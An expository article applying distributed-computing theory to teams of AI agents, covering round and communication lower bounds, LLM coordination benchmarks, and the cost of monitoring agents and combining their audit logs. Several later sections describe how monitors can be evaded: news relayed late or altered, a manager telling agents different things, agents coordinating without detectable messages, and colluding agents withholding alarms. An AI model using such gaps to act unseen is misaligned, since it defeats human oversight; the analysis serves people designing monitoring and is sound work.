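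Electing a leader, where exactly one agent must declare itself the leader, is just as slow. A ring of 100 agents has a diameter of 50. Suppose a deterministic protocol could elect a leader in 24 rounds on any such ring whose agents all have different names. The leader's decision can depend only on its own name and those of the 24 agents on each side, 49 names in all. A second ring that shares no names with the first also elects a leader. A third ring of 100 can contain the 49-agent stretches around both leaders. Each of the two agents receives the same messages there as in its original ring, so both declare themselves leader. Any deterministic protocol therefore needs at least 25 rounds. Fifty are enough if all agents keep forwarding the alphabetically first name they have heard.

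This proof relies on the agents having names. If they were identical and deterministic, all agents in a ring would receive the same messages and do the same thing in every round, so they could never single one out. *LoopBench* (2025) tested how well language models break this kind of symmetry on rings of 3, 5 and 11 agents, where each agent had to choose a colour different from its neighbours' colours. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 55% and 72% on a measure of how close the agents came to a valid colouring, while the small GPT-4.1 Nano scored near zero.

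### Colouring a ring

Colouring is a model for assigning roles so that no two neighbours have the same one. On a ring with an even number of agents, two colours must alternate, so one agent's choice determines everyone else's. Lecture slides from IRIF (2023), a computer science institute in Paris, include a proof that two-colouring a ring of 2n agents takes at least n rounds.

A third colour makes the problem almost entirely local. Nathan Linial proved in *Locality in distributed graph algorithms* (1992) that the number of rounds needed for three colours grows like log* n, the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. For a million, the successive results are about 19.9, 4.3, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1, so log* is 5. A deterministic protocol needs T ≥ ½ log* n − 1 rounds.

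*Linial's Lower Bound Made Easy* (Laurinharju and Suomela, 2014) gives a short proof. Each agent on the ring has a distinct number from 1 to n. After T rounds, an agent chooses its colour based on k = 2T + 1 numbers: its own and those of the T agents on each side. It is enough to consider stretches of the ring where the numbers increase.

Let A be the rule for choosing a colour, and let c be the number of colours it uses. We can define a second rule, B, that ignores the last of the k numbers and outputs the set of all colours A could give when the last number is larger than the ones before it. B treats each set as a single colour, so it uses at most 2^c colours. If B gave two neighbours the same set, that set would contain A's colour for the first neighbour. Some choice of the second neighbour's last number would then make A give both neighbours the same colour, which A never does. So B is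 also a valid colouring rule, which needs one number fewer than A but may use more colours.

Repeating this step eventually leaves a rule that uses only an agent's own number. Such a rule needs n colours, because any two agents might be neighbours. For T = 1, two steps raise the number of colours from 3 to 8 and then to 256, so one round is not enough for a ring of more than 256 agents. Each further round adds two more exponentials, which is why the bound involves log*.

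For colouring a ring of a million agents, Linial's lower bound is two rounds. An upper bound in *Exact bounds for distributed graph colouring* (2015) implies that six rounds are enough for any ring with fewer than 10^19,728 agents, provided they all know which direction is clockwise. Electing a leader in the million-agent ring takes at least 250,000 rounds.

### When an agent may crash

These bounds assume that messages arrive on time and that every agent works. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) weakens both assumptions. In its model, every message arrives exactly once and unaltered, but possibly after a very long delay, and one agent may stop without warning. The agents have no clocks, so they cannot tell a stopped agent from a slow one. Under these conditions, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the agents will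 ever reach a decision.

The proof follows "open" states, in which both decisions are still possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive. It first shows that some starting state is open. If none were, changing the inputs one agent at a time would produce two starting states that differ only in the input of one agent, P, but lead to different decisions. P might crash before it does anything. The others would then receive the same messages in both cases and make the same decision, which is a contradiction.

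The second step shows that the network can always deliver the message that has waited longest and still leave the decision open, if it first delivers other messages in a suitable order. Suppose this failed for a message m to agent P, so that delivering m always settled the decision. Then there would be two states, one delivery apart, where delivering m leads to 0 from the first and to 1 from the second. If the delivery separating them goes to a different agent, it and m can be delivered in either order with the same result, so the two states can't lead to different decisions. If it also goes to P, suppose P pauses. The other agents can't wait forever, because P may have crashed, so they decide without it. But P may only be slow, and its next steps could still lead to either value, which contradicts the decision already made.

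The network can keep repeating the second step, so that every message is eventually delivered but the agents never decide. The problem is impossible to solve because an agent can crash at any moment. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that works if a majority of the agents are alive at the start and no agent crashes during the run.

### When an agent may lie

A faulty agent may also send different messages to different agents. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army whose generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Researchers now call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way. With unsigned messages, the generals can solve the problem only if more than two thirds of them are loyal.

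Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one of them may be a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and they must obey a loyal commander. Suppose the first lieutenant receives "attack", and the second reports having received "retreat". If the second lieutenant is the traitor and is lying, the first must attack, because the commander is loyal. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so it attacks in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant retreats when the commander is the traitor, so the two loyal lieutenants fail to agree. Larger armies have the same problem when a third of their generals are traitors, since three generals could each simulate a third of the army.

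A team of ten can therefore cope with three Byzantine agents, and a team of three with none. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, list two more classical conditions. With B Byzantine agents, exact agreement needs at least B + 1 rounds. If some agents have no direct link to each other, the network must also stay connected after the removal of any 2B agents. Removing two agents can split a ring, so a ring cannot cope with even one Byzantine agent.

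*The Byzantine Generals Problem* also shows that the two-thirds limit disappears when messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. The first lieutenant could then ask to see the signed order, which would expose a commander who had signed two different orders.

### Ways round the limits

Applying these theorems to AI teams is an inference, because they are not about language models. Most teams run on software with a clock, which can stop waiting for an agent after, say, ten minutes. The crash theorem does not apply to these teams as long as replies arrive within that limit. If the limit is too short, the team may give up on an agent that is still working and later returns with outdated information.

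A common solution guarantees that agents never make conflicting decisions, but guarantees a decision only when delays stay within bounds. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies this to AI agents, which act only after they agree. A slow network can therefore stall them but cannot make them act on different decisions. The design leaves open how the team should recover from a long delay.

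Protocols that cannot use time limits need randomness instead. *Sharpedo* (2026) describes a method in which each agent proposes a decision in its own run of the protocol, and a random draw afterwards determines whose run counts, so an attacker cannot know in advance which agent to delay. The method requires on the order of n² messages. A team of language models does not have such a protocol just because the models usually pick their words partly at random.

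Signatures are easy to add, because the software that carries the messages can sign them. A shared board has a similar effect, since everyone reads the same text. But a signed message may still be false, because a signature only proves who sent it. Copies of one model may share a weakness, so assuming that fewer than a third will fail is less safe for them than for independently built machines.

### AgentsNet

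*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) turns five problems from this theory into a test for language models. Each agent has a name, knows its neighbours' names and exchanges text with them in rounds. The main test used ten models and 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. A run counts as solved only if the agents' final answers together form a valid solution. The table gives the share of runs solved by three of the models, along with theoretical lower bounds on the number of rounds needed.

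| Task | What the agents must do | Rounds, at least | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | all name the same value, 0 or 1 | order D | 99% | 100% | 69% |
| Leader election | exactly one says it is the leader | order D | 89% | 96% | 19% |
| Matching | form pairs until no two neighbours are both single | order log* n | 75% | 55% | 18% |
| Colouring | choose a different group from every neighbour | order log* n | 62% | 58% | 14% |
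| Vertex cover | choose coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with none to spare | order log* n | 73% | 40% | 8% |

The models did best on the tasks that need the most rounds in theory, partly because the test allowed plenty of rounds (2D + 1) for consensus and leader election. The consensus task was also easier than the classical problem because the agents had no starting values, so a team of identical models could succeed by all choosing the same default. In the other three tasks, many agents had to make compatible choices at the same time, and a single conflict made the run fail.

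Success generally fell as the networks grew. In a separate test with 20 to 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost nothing with 100. Part of this decline comes from strict scoring, because one agent's mistake fails the whole run. If each agent independently made a mistake 3% of the time, a team of 16 would get everything right in 61% of runs, but a team of 100 would do so in only 5%.

Grötschla and colleagues also read the transcripts. In one matching run, two neighbours, Kyle and Dorothy, told each other in the second round that they were pairing up with other agents. When those plans failed, neither told the other, and each reported at the end that it had found no available partner. In many other cases, agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed one without telling their neighbours.

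An ordinary program avoids these mistakes. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, ran colouring, matching and vertex cover on networks of 16 agents. A standard algorithm in Python solved every case. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better at colouring when it received parts of the algorithm as hints, but when it received the whole algorithm for matching, it did worse than with no help.

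### Consensus experiments in 2026

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked agents to agree on one of their starting values, which were numbers between 0 and 50. Each agent could message all the others for up to 50 rounds. Of 600 runs without a Byzantine agent, 41.6% succeeded, with rates of 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failed runs ended without a decision. Merely mentioning that Byzantine agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

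No theorem rules out agreement here. If all agents adopted the lowest number from the first round, they would agree immediately. The models could use such a rule but often failed to settle on one.

Anand and Pappas had fifteen honest copies of the small model Llama-3.2-3B try to agree on a number while Byzantine agents tried to prevent agreement. In theory, fifteen honest agents can cope with up to seven Byzantine ones, but with two, they agreed in only one of ten runs at the standard setting. Anand and Pappas then gave the agents part of a rule, a filter that removed the B highest and B lowest numbers before each agent saw the rest, where B is the number of Byzantine agents. The honest agents then agreed in all ten runs. The filter might do less well against other Byzantine agents, because the ones tested always pushed towards the extremes, which it removes.

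Newer models are better at finding a common rule, but the shape of the network still matters. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents chose between red and blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if all settled on its preferred colour, £0.15 if all settled on the other, and nothing otherwise. Six older open models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, while ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180.

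The hardest network for ChatGPT consisted of nine tight groups of four with few links between them. Agents could always see their neighbours' colours. They reached consensus in 18 of 30 games when they could also send messages to their neighbours, but never without messages. In two less clustered networks, they succeeded in 60 of 60 games with messages and 51 of 60 without. An agent that only follows the majority of its neighbours can get stuck when its own group agrees but the next group has chosen the other colour. ChatGPT's messages often described the network beyond the sender's neighbours, information that agents in separate groups lack.

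If every agent can see all the others' opinions, distance no longer matters, but the agents still have to count those opinions correctly. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) uses simulations to estimate that consensus breaks down above about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4-Turbo, because these models become worse at recognising the majority as groups grow. It finds no such limit for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which counted perfectly.

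Agents can also agree on something false. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents. Populations based on four of the eight models tested confidently adopted false claims, and how well connected the network was did not explain the outcome. All these experiments tested agreement on a single value or claim, which is simpler than agreement on many objectives.

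### How much faster a team can work

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues measured the overhead of coordination on ordinary programming work. They gave 20 small jobs to teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and varied how many of the jobs formed a chain in which each depended on the one before.

They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967 for the speed-up from using s processors. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, the speed-up is

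S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a fraction p = 0.9 of the work can be done in parallel, five agents finish that part in 0.9/5 = 0.18 of the original time, and the rest takes 0.1. The total is 0.28, so the team is about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. Even with unlimited agents, it could be at most ten times as fast.

| Jobs in the chain | p | Amdahl's law, five agents | Best schedule, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
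| 2 of 20 | 0.9 | 3.6× | 5× |
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 1.7× | 2× |
| 16 of 20 | 0.2 | 1.2× | 1.25× |

The last column assumes that all jobs take equally long and that communication takes no time. Amdahl's law assumes that nothing else happens during the serial part, but in these tasks four agents can do independent jobs while the fifth works through the chain. The formula is therefore a useful guide, but the actual speedup can exceed it.

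In the first experiment, a program assigned the jobs in advance. As predicted, teams gained more when the jobs were more parallel. On the most parallel tasks, the typical speed-up across team sizes was 2.19, significantly below Amdahl's prediction. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own jobs. The median speed-up over all runs was 0.88, so these teams were typically slower than a single agent. With assigned jobs, the median was 1.36. Self-organising agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, or started jobs whose prerequisites were missing. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the assigned teams. The self-organising teams also spent more rounds without finishing anything and sent more messages, including one run in which an agent sent the same status report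 13 times in a row.

The one advantage of self-organising was that slow agents caused less delay. When jobs were assigned, the slowest agent in a round typically finished 2.64 seconds later than average, and the others had to wait for it. The gap was 1.42 seconds when agents could take over unfinished work.

The comparison probably makes self-organising teams look better than they were, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that timed out and excluded those that never finished. Only self-organising teams needed repeats. The assigned teams also had an advantage, because the program was given all the dependencies beforehand and used no tokens. A language model acting as manager would have to work out the dependencies and could get them wrong.

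### What a monitor can know, and when

The round bounds also apply to a monitor attached to one agent, although this is an inference. In a ring of 100 agents, news from the opposite side takes at least 50 rounds to reach the monitor. If a round lasts 30 seconds, the monitor learns of a problem at least 25 minutes late. An order to stop takes at least another 25 minutes to travel back, so the agent responsible has acted for at least 100 more rounds by the time it arrives. Choosing the best position in a network can at most halve the delay, because some agent is always at least half the network's diameter away. The agents that relay the news may also omit or change it.

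Several monitors can together cover every link without delay. Grötschla and colleagues suggest placing them on a vertex cover, a set of agents that includes at least one end of every link. A ring of 100 agents needs 50 monitors, and a group of ten agents that can all message each other needs nine. Each monitor sees its own messages immediately, but combining what the monitors have seen again takes up to D rounds unless they have a faster connection of their own.

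If a central manager passes on all messages, a monitor can read everything in one place, as with a shared board, and a team of ten needs only ten links instead of the 45 needed to connect every pair. The manager can also settle disagreements by making the decision itself, and it can prevent two agents from doing the same job. But it has to read everything, and the whole team stops if it fails. It can also tell different agents different things without their noticing, because they have no direct links for comparing messages. To detect this, a monitor has to read the manager's messages to every agent, not just one.

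The neighbour-only model also offers a test for hidden communication. If an agent reliably responds to a random event ten links away after only five rounds, the information must have reached it by some other route. Agreement alone is much weaker evidence, because agents that reason alike can make compatible choices without sending anything. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to divide goals among themselves, and five of the seven models resolved more than 90% of conflicts over the same goal in the first round without negotiating. A monitor that looks only for messages will miss this kind of coordination.

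## Combining the logs of many agents

Several monitors can watch a network that is too large for one, but they must then combine what they saw. This requires bits of communication as well as rounds, and for some questions the monitors can do little better than send each other everything they saw.

Suppose 100 agents work with customers' files, and each agent may read a different field, such as the address or salary. A privacy rule forbids the team from reading every field of the same customer. Each agent has its own monitor, which logs the customers whose files the agent has opened. No single log shows a violation, because every agent may read its own field in any file. The team has broken the rule if some customer is in all 100 logs.

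Theorists call this problem set disjointness. Each of k parties holds a set drawn from n possible items (here, customers), and the parties must decide whether any item is in all k sets. If no item is, the sets count as disjoint, even if some of them overlap. The theorems concern abstract players and machines rather than language models, so applying them to the logs of AI agents is an inference.

### Two logs

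For two monitors that use no randomness and make no errors, a fooling set gives the bound, as it did for equality. For each set S of customers, there is a pair of logs in which the first monitor has S and the second has every customer outside S. There are 2^n such pairs, and the two logs in each pair are disjoint. If the pairs for two different sets, S and T, had the same transcript, the monitors would also answer "disjoint" when the first held S and the second held everything outside T, and when the first held T and the second held everything outside S. But S and T differ in at least one customer, and that customer is in both logs in one of these mixed pairs, so the answer would be wrong. Each of the 2^n pairs therefore needs its own transcript. Overlapping logs need at least one more transcript, so the monitors must exchange at least n + 1 bits. *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the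 Message Passing Model* (Braverman, Ellen and colleagues, 2013) gives the same figure.

Randomness reduced the communication needed to test equality to a few bits, but for this problem it saves at most a constant factor. Kalyanasundaram, Schnitger and Razborov proved that even randomised protocols need on the order of n bits. *The Communication Complexity of Multiparty Set Disjointness Under Product Distributions* (Roth, 2020) sketches a later proof that uses information theory. It considers random logs in which one special customer, chosen at random, appears in each log independently with probability one half. Every other customer is in neither log, only the first, or only the second, with equal probability. The right answer then depends only on the special customer, but the monitors don't know who that is. If they exchange far fewer than n bits, they typically reveal far less than one bit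 about that customer, which is too little to tell whether both logs contain the customer.

A fingerprint can test whether two logs are equal because a single difference has an even chance of changing it. Two logs with no customers in common differ in hundreds of thousands of places, so one shared customer is much harder to detect from a short summary.

### A hundred logs

*On Information Complexity in the Broadcast Model* (Braverman and Oshman, 2015) proves that k monitors sharing a board need on the order of n log k + k bits, and gives a protocol that achieves this without randomness.

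In this protocol, the monitors take turns crossing off customers who are missing from their own logs, and skip those already crossed off. If every customer ends up crossed off, the team has kept the rule. Naming one of a million customers takes 20 bits, so crossing them off one at a time could take 20 million bits.

The monitors can use fewer bits by crossing off customers in batches. If the logs are disjoint, each of the z remaining customers is missing from at least one log, so at least one of the k monitors can cross off z/k of them. It posts the batch as a single choice of z/k customers out of z. There are at most (ek)^(z/k) such choices, where e is about 2.718, so each customer takes at most log2(ek) bits. For 100 monitors that is about 8.1 bits per customer, or about 8.1 million bits for all the customers. This saving depends on the monitors taking turns, and they need more bits if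 they may use only a few rounds.

The factor log k is unavoidable because, in the hardest cases, only a few logs lack each customer. A transcript that correctly ends in "disjoint" must then identify, for each customer, a log that probably lacks that customer, and identifying one log out of k takes log k bits. The additional k bits are necessary because a monitor that stays silent might hold the only log from which a customer is missing.

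*Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (Kazemi and Jog, 2026) gives a simpler proof. It compares the case where every log contains a given customer with the case where each of the k logs lacks that customer with probability 1/√k. For 100 logs this probability is 10%, so the monitors need to check roughly ten logs to notice a difference. An event with a probability of 10% has 0.47 bits of entropy, so ten honest answers reveal about 4.7 bits. In general, the answers reveal on the order of log k bits, and Kazemi and Jog prove that no amount of back-and-forth can reduce this by more than a constant factor.

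Braverman and colleagues proved that if the monitors can only exchange private messages with a coordinator, the required communication rises to the order of nk bits, where n is the number of customers and k is the number of monitors. The result holds when k is at least on the order of log n, which is about 20 for a million customers.

The hard inputs in the proof mix two kinds of customer. An "easy" customer is missing from about half the logs, but a "hard" customer is missing from only one, which the coordinator has to find. The coordinator could collect all the logs in full, but most of what it received would concern easy customers. It could instead sample a few logs to find out which customers are hard, then ask the monitors only about those. But the list of hard customers takes on the order of n bits, and the coordinator has to send it to each monitor separately, whereas on a board it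 could post the list once. The proof shows that every protocol needs one of these two kinds of communication or a mixture of them.

Ignoring constants, the lower bound for a million customers and 100 agents is 6.6 million bits on a shared board and 100 million bits with private messages. Sending all the logs in full, with one bit per customer, also takes 100 million bits, so no protocol with private messages can improve on full copies by more than a constant factor.

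The board appears to need less communication partly because each post counts only once in the theory, however many monitors read it. If the board is a server that delivers every post to the other 99 monitors, the protocol with batches causes about 800 million bits of traffic. Copying all the logs to one place would cause about 100 million.

The bound for private messages also applies to dividing up work. Braverman and colleagues show that k agents must exchange on the order of nk bits to divide n tasks among themselves when each agent can do only some of the tasks. A manager assigning jobs to agents with different permissions faces this problem if only the agents know what they can do.

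The proof also shows a limit on confidentiality, which matters if the monitors belong to different companies. For a constant fraction of the monitors, either the monitor learns on the order of n bits about the other logs, or it reveals that much about its own log to the others combined. Cryptographic protocols from the 1980s can spread this information so that no group of fewer than half the monitors learns more than the answer, but the messages as a whole still contain it.

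### Keeping a running count

An overseer may want to track a quantity while the agents work, such as the total number of emails they have sent. *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, 2008) introduced a model for this. Each of k sites sees events as they happen, and a coordinator must be able to report some function of all the events at any moment. To know the exact total at all times, the coordinator needs a message for every event, so the model allows a relative error ε.

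The simplest task is to raise an alarm when the sites' combined count of emails reaches a threshold. Suppose the alarm must go off by the millionth email but not before the 990,000th, so ε is 1%. In the protocol without randomness, each of 100 sites first sends one bit for every 5,000 emails. After 100 bits, the coordinator has counted 500,000 emails and signals the sites to send a bit for every 2,500, including any they have not yet reported. After another 100 bits it has counted 750,000, and it halves the step again. There are always too few unreported emails for the total to reach a million before the alarm. After seven rounds the coordinator has counted more than 99% of the million and raises the alarm. By then it has received 700 bits, and it has also sent each site a short signal between rounds.

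A randomised alarm uses on the order of 1/ε² bits for an error of ε, regardless of the number of sites. For 100 sites and an error of 1%, this is about 10,000 bits, so randomness doesn't help. For 10,000 sites and an error of 10%, it is about 100 bits, compared with 33,000 without randomness.

Tracking the total itself takes more communication. Without randomness, each site can report whenever its count has grown by a factor of 1 + ε. For N events, this takes on the order of (k/ε) log N messages, and no deterministic protocol does better. In *Randomized Algorithms for Tracking Distributed Count, Frequencies, and Ranks*, Huang, Yi and Zhang (2011) reduced this to the order of (√k/ε) log N messages, provided k is at most 1/ε². They let each site report at random times. The sites' errors are then independent and partly cancel, so their sum is typically only √k times one site's error, rather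 than k times. Each site can therefore be less accurate and send fewer reports. The coordinator has to tell the sites how often to report as the total grows. If messages can only travel from the sites to the coordinator, randomness saves at most a constant factor.

Their guarantee assumes that the events do not depend on the coordinator's estimates. Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer (2025), in *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting*, showed that the estimated total can be wrong if agents see the estimates and react to them. They also designed a protocol that uses the same amount of communication and stays accurate even if whoever chooses the events sees every message and the protocol's internal state.

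In each round of the new protocol, the coordinator first collects the exact total, n0. Each site then reports every new event with probability √k/(ε n0), up to a constant. For 100 sites, an error of 1% and a million events so far, this probability is one in a thousand, so the coordinator adds 1,000 to its estimate for each report. After 100 reports, it collects the exact total again. By then there have been about 100,000 new events, and the typical error is about 10,000, or 1% of the original million. Events at every site have the same chance of being reported, so choosing a particular site gives no advantage.

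Counting distinct items is harder because the same customer may appear in several logs, and adding up the logs' lengths would count that customer more than once. Woodruff and Zhang (2011) proved in *Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring* that k sites sending private messages need on the order of k/ε² bits, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate the count with error ε. On a shared board, k + 1/ε² bits are enough. The sites agree on a random sample of the possible items, sized so that about 1/ε² of the sampled items appear in the logs. The first site posts the sampled items in its log, and each later site posts only those not already on the board.

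The table gives the costs for 100 sites and an error of 1%, ignoring constants and, for distinct items, logarithmic factors.

| Task | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, no randomness | k log(1/ε) | 700 bits |
| Alarm, randomised | 1/ε² | 10,000 bits |
| Running total up to a billion, no randomness | (k/ε) log N | 300,000 messages |
| Running total up to a billion, randomised | (√k/ε) log N | 30,000 messages |
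| Distinct items, private messages | k/ε² | 1 million bits |
| Distinct items, shared board | k + 1/ε² | 10,000 bits |

Counting distinct items exactly takes far more communication than estimating their number. In *When Distributed Computation is Communication Expensive*, Woodruff and Zhang (2013) consider 1,000 sites and a billion possible items. An estimate within 1% takes about 66 million bits, while an exact count takes on the order of a billion, even if only ten million different items occur.

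### What a short certificate can prove

Many checks need much less communication than disjointness. Two monitors can compare fingerprints to find out whether their logs are identical. Proving that a team has broken the privacy rule also takes little communication. Someone who already suspects a particular customer can name that customer in 20 bits, and each of the 100 monitors can confirm or deny in one bit.

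A short certificate can show that the team broke the rule, but proving that the team kept it can take about n bits. Suppose someone who has seen all the logs writes a certificate that two of them are disjoint, and each monitor checks it against its own log. If the same certificate worked for the pairs built from S and from T, both monitors would also accept it for the mixed pairs, one of which overlaps. There must therefore be 2^n different certificates, so some of them must be about n bits long.

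Other properties do have short certificates. In *Proof labeling schemes*, Korman, Kutten and Peleg introduced a way to check properties of a whole network locally. A prover gives every agent a certificate, and each agent compares its own with those of its neighbours. If the property holds, there must be certificates that all agents accept. If it doesn't hold, at least one agent must raise an alarm whatever the prover has written, so the agents don't need to trust the prover.

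*Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) explains how certificates work for a spanning tree, which connects the whole network without loops. For a team of agents, the tree could be a chain of command in which everyone except one manager takes instructions from exactly one neighbour. Each agent's certificate contains the manager's name and the number of steps from that agent to the manager. Every agent checks that its neighbours' certificates have the same name as its own certificate and that its superior is one step closer to the manager. An agent at zero steps checks that the name is its own.

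Agents in a loop can't all accept, because the distance to the manager would have to fall at every link around the loop. If there were two managers, the certificates would contain two names, and some pair of neighbours would find that the names in their certificates differ. For a million agents, each certificate needs about 40 bits, 20 for the name and 20 for the distance. The tree can also be used to certify a total, such as the number of agents with internet access. Each certificate then includes the count for the agent's own branch, and each agent checks that its count equals the sum of its direct subordinates' counts, plus one if it has internet access itself.

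Certifying that two halves of a network have the same wiring takes much larger certificates. Suppose two groups of 500 agents are connected only by a long chain of other agents. The agents on the chain see neither group in full, so their certificates must contain essentially the whole wiring plan. If one certificate worked for two different plans, someone could join a group with one plan to a group with the other, and no agent would notice. A group of 500 agents has 124,750 possible links, so the certificate needs roughly that many bits. In general the size grows like n², where n is the number of agents. Certificates never need to be larger than that if the agents' own data take up little space, because a complete map of the network is then enough to certify any property.

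Disjointness gives lower bounds on the size of certificates. One proof uses it to show that it takes at least on the order of n/k bits to certify that no two of n agents are more than k links apart. *Reductions in local certification* (Esperet and Zeitoun, 2025) presents a method for transferring such bounds from one property to another, and shows that many classical properties need certificates whose size grows as a power of n. Korman and colleagues found that checking a result can take more communication than computing it.

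Certificates can come from an untrusted source, but whoever checks them must be honest, because an agent that helped break a rule could fail to raise the alarm. For AI teams, it is therefore safer to have the monitors run the checks.

### How much of this applies to real logs

The bounds for disjointness apply to the worst case, and ordinary logs often require much less communication. Suppose each of the 100 agents has opened only 1,000 of the million files. One monitor can post the list of its agent's 1,000 files in 20,000 bits. A file missing from this list can't be in every log, so the other monitors only need to cross files off the list, using at most 10 bits per file. The total is about 30,000 bits, compared with 8.1 million for the protocol with batches.

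Two monitors with short logs can do better still. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a result by Håstad and Wigderson that checking whether two sets of s items overlap takes only on the order of s bits, however many possible items there are. The monitors share a list of random subsets of all the customers. The first monitor finds a subset that contains all 1,000 of its customers and sends the subset's position in the list, which takes about 1,000 bits. The second monitor deletes the customers in its log that are outside that subset, which removes about half of those the logs do not share. The monitors then swap roles and repeat. Shared customers are never deleted, while disjoint logs soon become empty. This takes roughly 3,000 bits in total, but the first step requires a search through about 2^1,000 subsets, so in practice it would be easier to send the 20,000 bits.

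Statistical independence between the logs can also help. Roth shows that k independent logs take on the order of n^(1−1/k) + k bits, up to powers of log n, if a small average error is acceptable. Ignoring the log factors, two independent logs of a million possible customers take about 1,000 bits instead of a million. On a shared board, independence saves less as the number of logs grows. With private messages, it saves a lot only when there are very many logs. However, agents that work on the same project are unlikely to have independent logs, because they tend to open the same files.

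How the logs are divided also affects how much communication a check takes. Woodruff and Zhang recommend keeping related data at the same site where possible. In the privacy example, the check takes a lot of communication because each agent has its own log. If the entries were grouped by customer instead, a program could count how many different agents had opened each file and raise an alarm when the count reached 100. An entry needs 20 bits for the customer and 7 for the agent, so 100,000 entries take 2.7 million bits, or about 340 kilobytes.

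The case for a shared audit log is strong. The lower bounds show that splitting the logs between monitors can be wasteful, but they don't prevent anyone from putting all the logs in one place. Even the worst case of 100 million bits is only 12.5 megabytes, which an ordinary network can carry in seconds. But a shared log exposes everything if someone breaks into it, and some companies may not be allowed to share their entries.

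Reading the combined logs can take more work than moving them. A program can match customer numbers almost instantly, but many rules concern the meaning of what agents write. If each of 100 agents writes 10,000 words a day, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read one day's output. A language model reads faster, but it may miss a connection between distant entries.

Monitoring only some of the agents takes less work but can miss violations. The Cooperative AI Foundation has put out a call for tools that can detect unwanted coordination from partial observations of what agents do and write. The call does not mention communication complexity, but disjointness shows a limit for such tools. If a customer is in 99 of the 100 logs and the last log is missing, the 99 logs are not enough to determine whether the team broke the rule, unless those logs also contain clues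 about what the last agent did.

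## Agreement among many agents on many objectives

A check on combined logs assumes that everyone already agrees on the rule. But people and AI agents may disagree about how good an outcome is or how likely it is. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment, getting AI systems to act as people want, as a problem of reaching agreement. N agents, including people, exchange messages until their estimates are close on each of M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Nayebi asks how much communication this takes.

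### Why rational agents end up agreeing

The analysis builds on a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Aumann considered two such agents with the same prior but different evidence. If their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal.

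Suppose Alice and Bob both think a machine is as likely to be faulty as healthy, and each has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. Alice's sensor indicates a fault, so she tells Bob that the chance of a fault is 70%. Bob's sensor indicates that the machine is healthy. He infers her reading from her estimate, and because the two readings cancel out, he says 50%. Alice can now infer his reading and also moves to 50%. Agreement can take more exchanges when an estimate reveals only part of the evidence behind it.

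Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) shows that two agents with a common prior can approximately agree on an estimate of a quantity between 0 and 1 by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Their estimates will then be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof tracks the average square of the estimates. When Alice announces her estimate a, Bob updates to a new estimate b. Given only a, the average value of b is a, so the average of b² exceeds the average of a² by the average of (b − a)². If Alice and Bob still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this increase is at least δε². The same is true when Bob speaks and Alice updates. Since the squares cannot exceed 1, the agents can remain this far apart for at most 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 messages when ε = δ = 0.1.

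Aaronson also shows that two-bit messages are enough for a bound of the same order. The paper's best lower bound that applies to every protocol is only on the order of log(1/ε) bits. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an upper bound of order 1/ε bits, but for a different definition of approximate agreement.

None of these bounds depends on how much the agents know. By contrast, computing a random function of two n-bit inputs, even approximately, takes on the order of n bits of communication. Agreement takes less because the agents only have to match each other, not be right. In the connector example, both agents start at 50%, so they agree perfectly without exchanging a message, even though neither knows whether the connectors match.

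Agreement can also be a poor basis for a decision. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), agents repeatedly name the action they expect to be best. They may exchange arbitrarily many bits before they agree, even in games with low communication complexity. The agreement becomes exponentially less useful as the game's communication complexity rises.

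### Nayebi's lower bound

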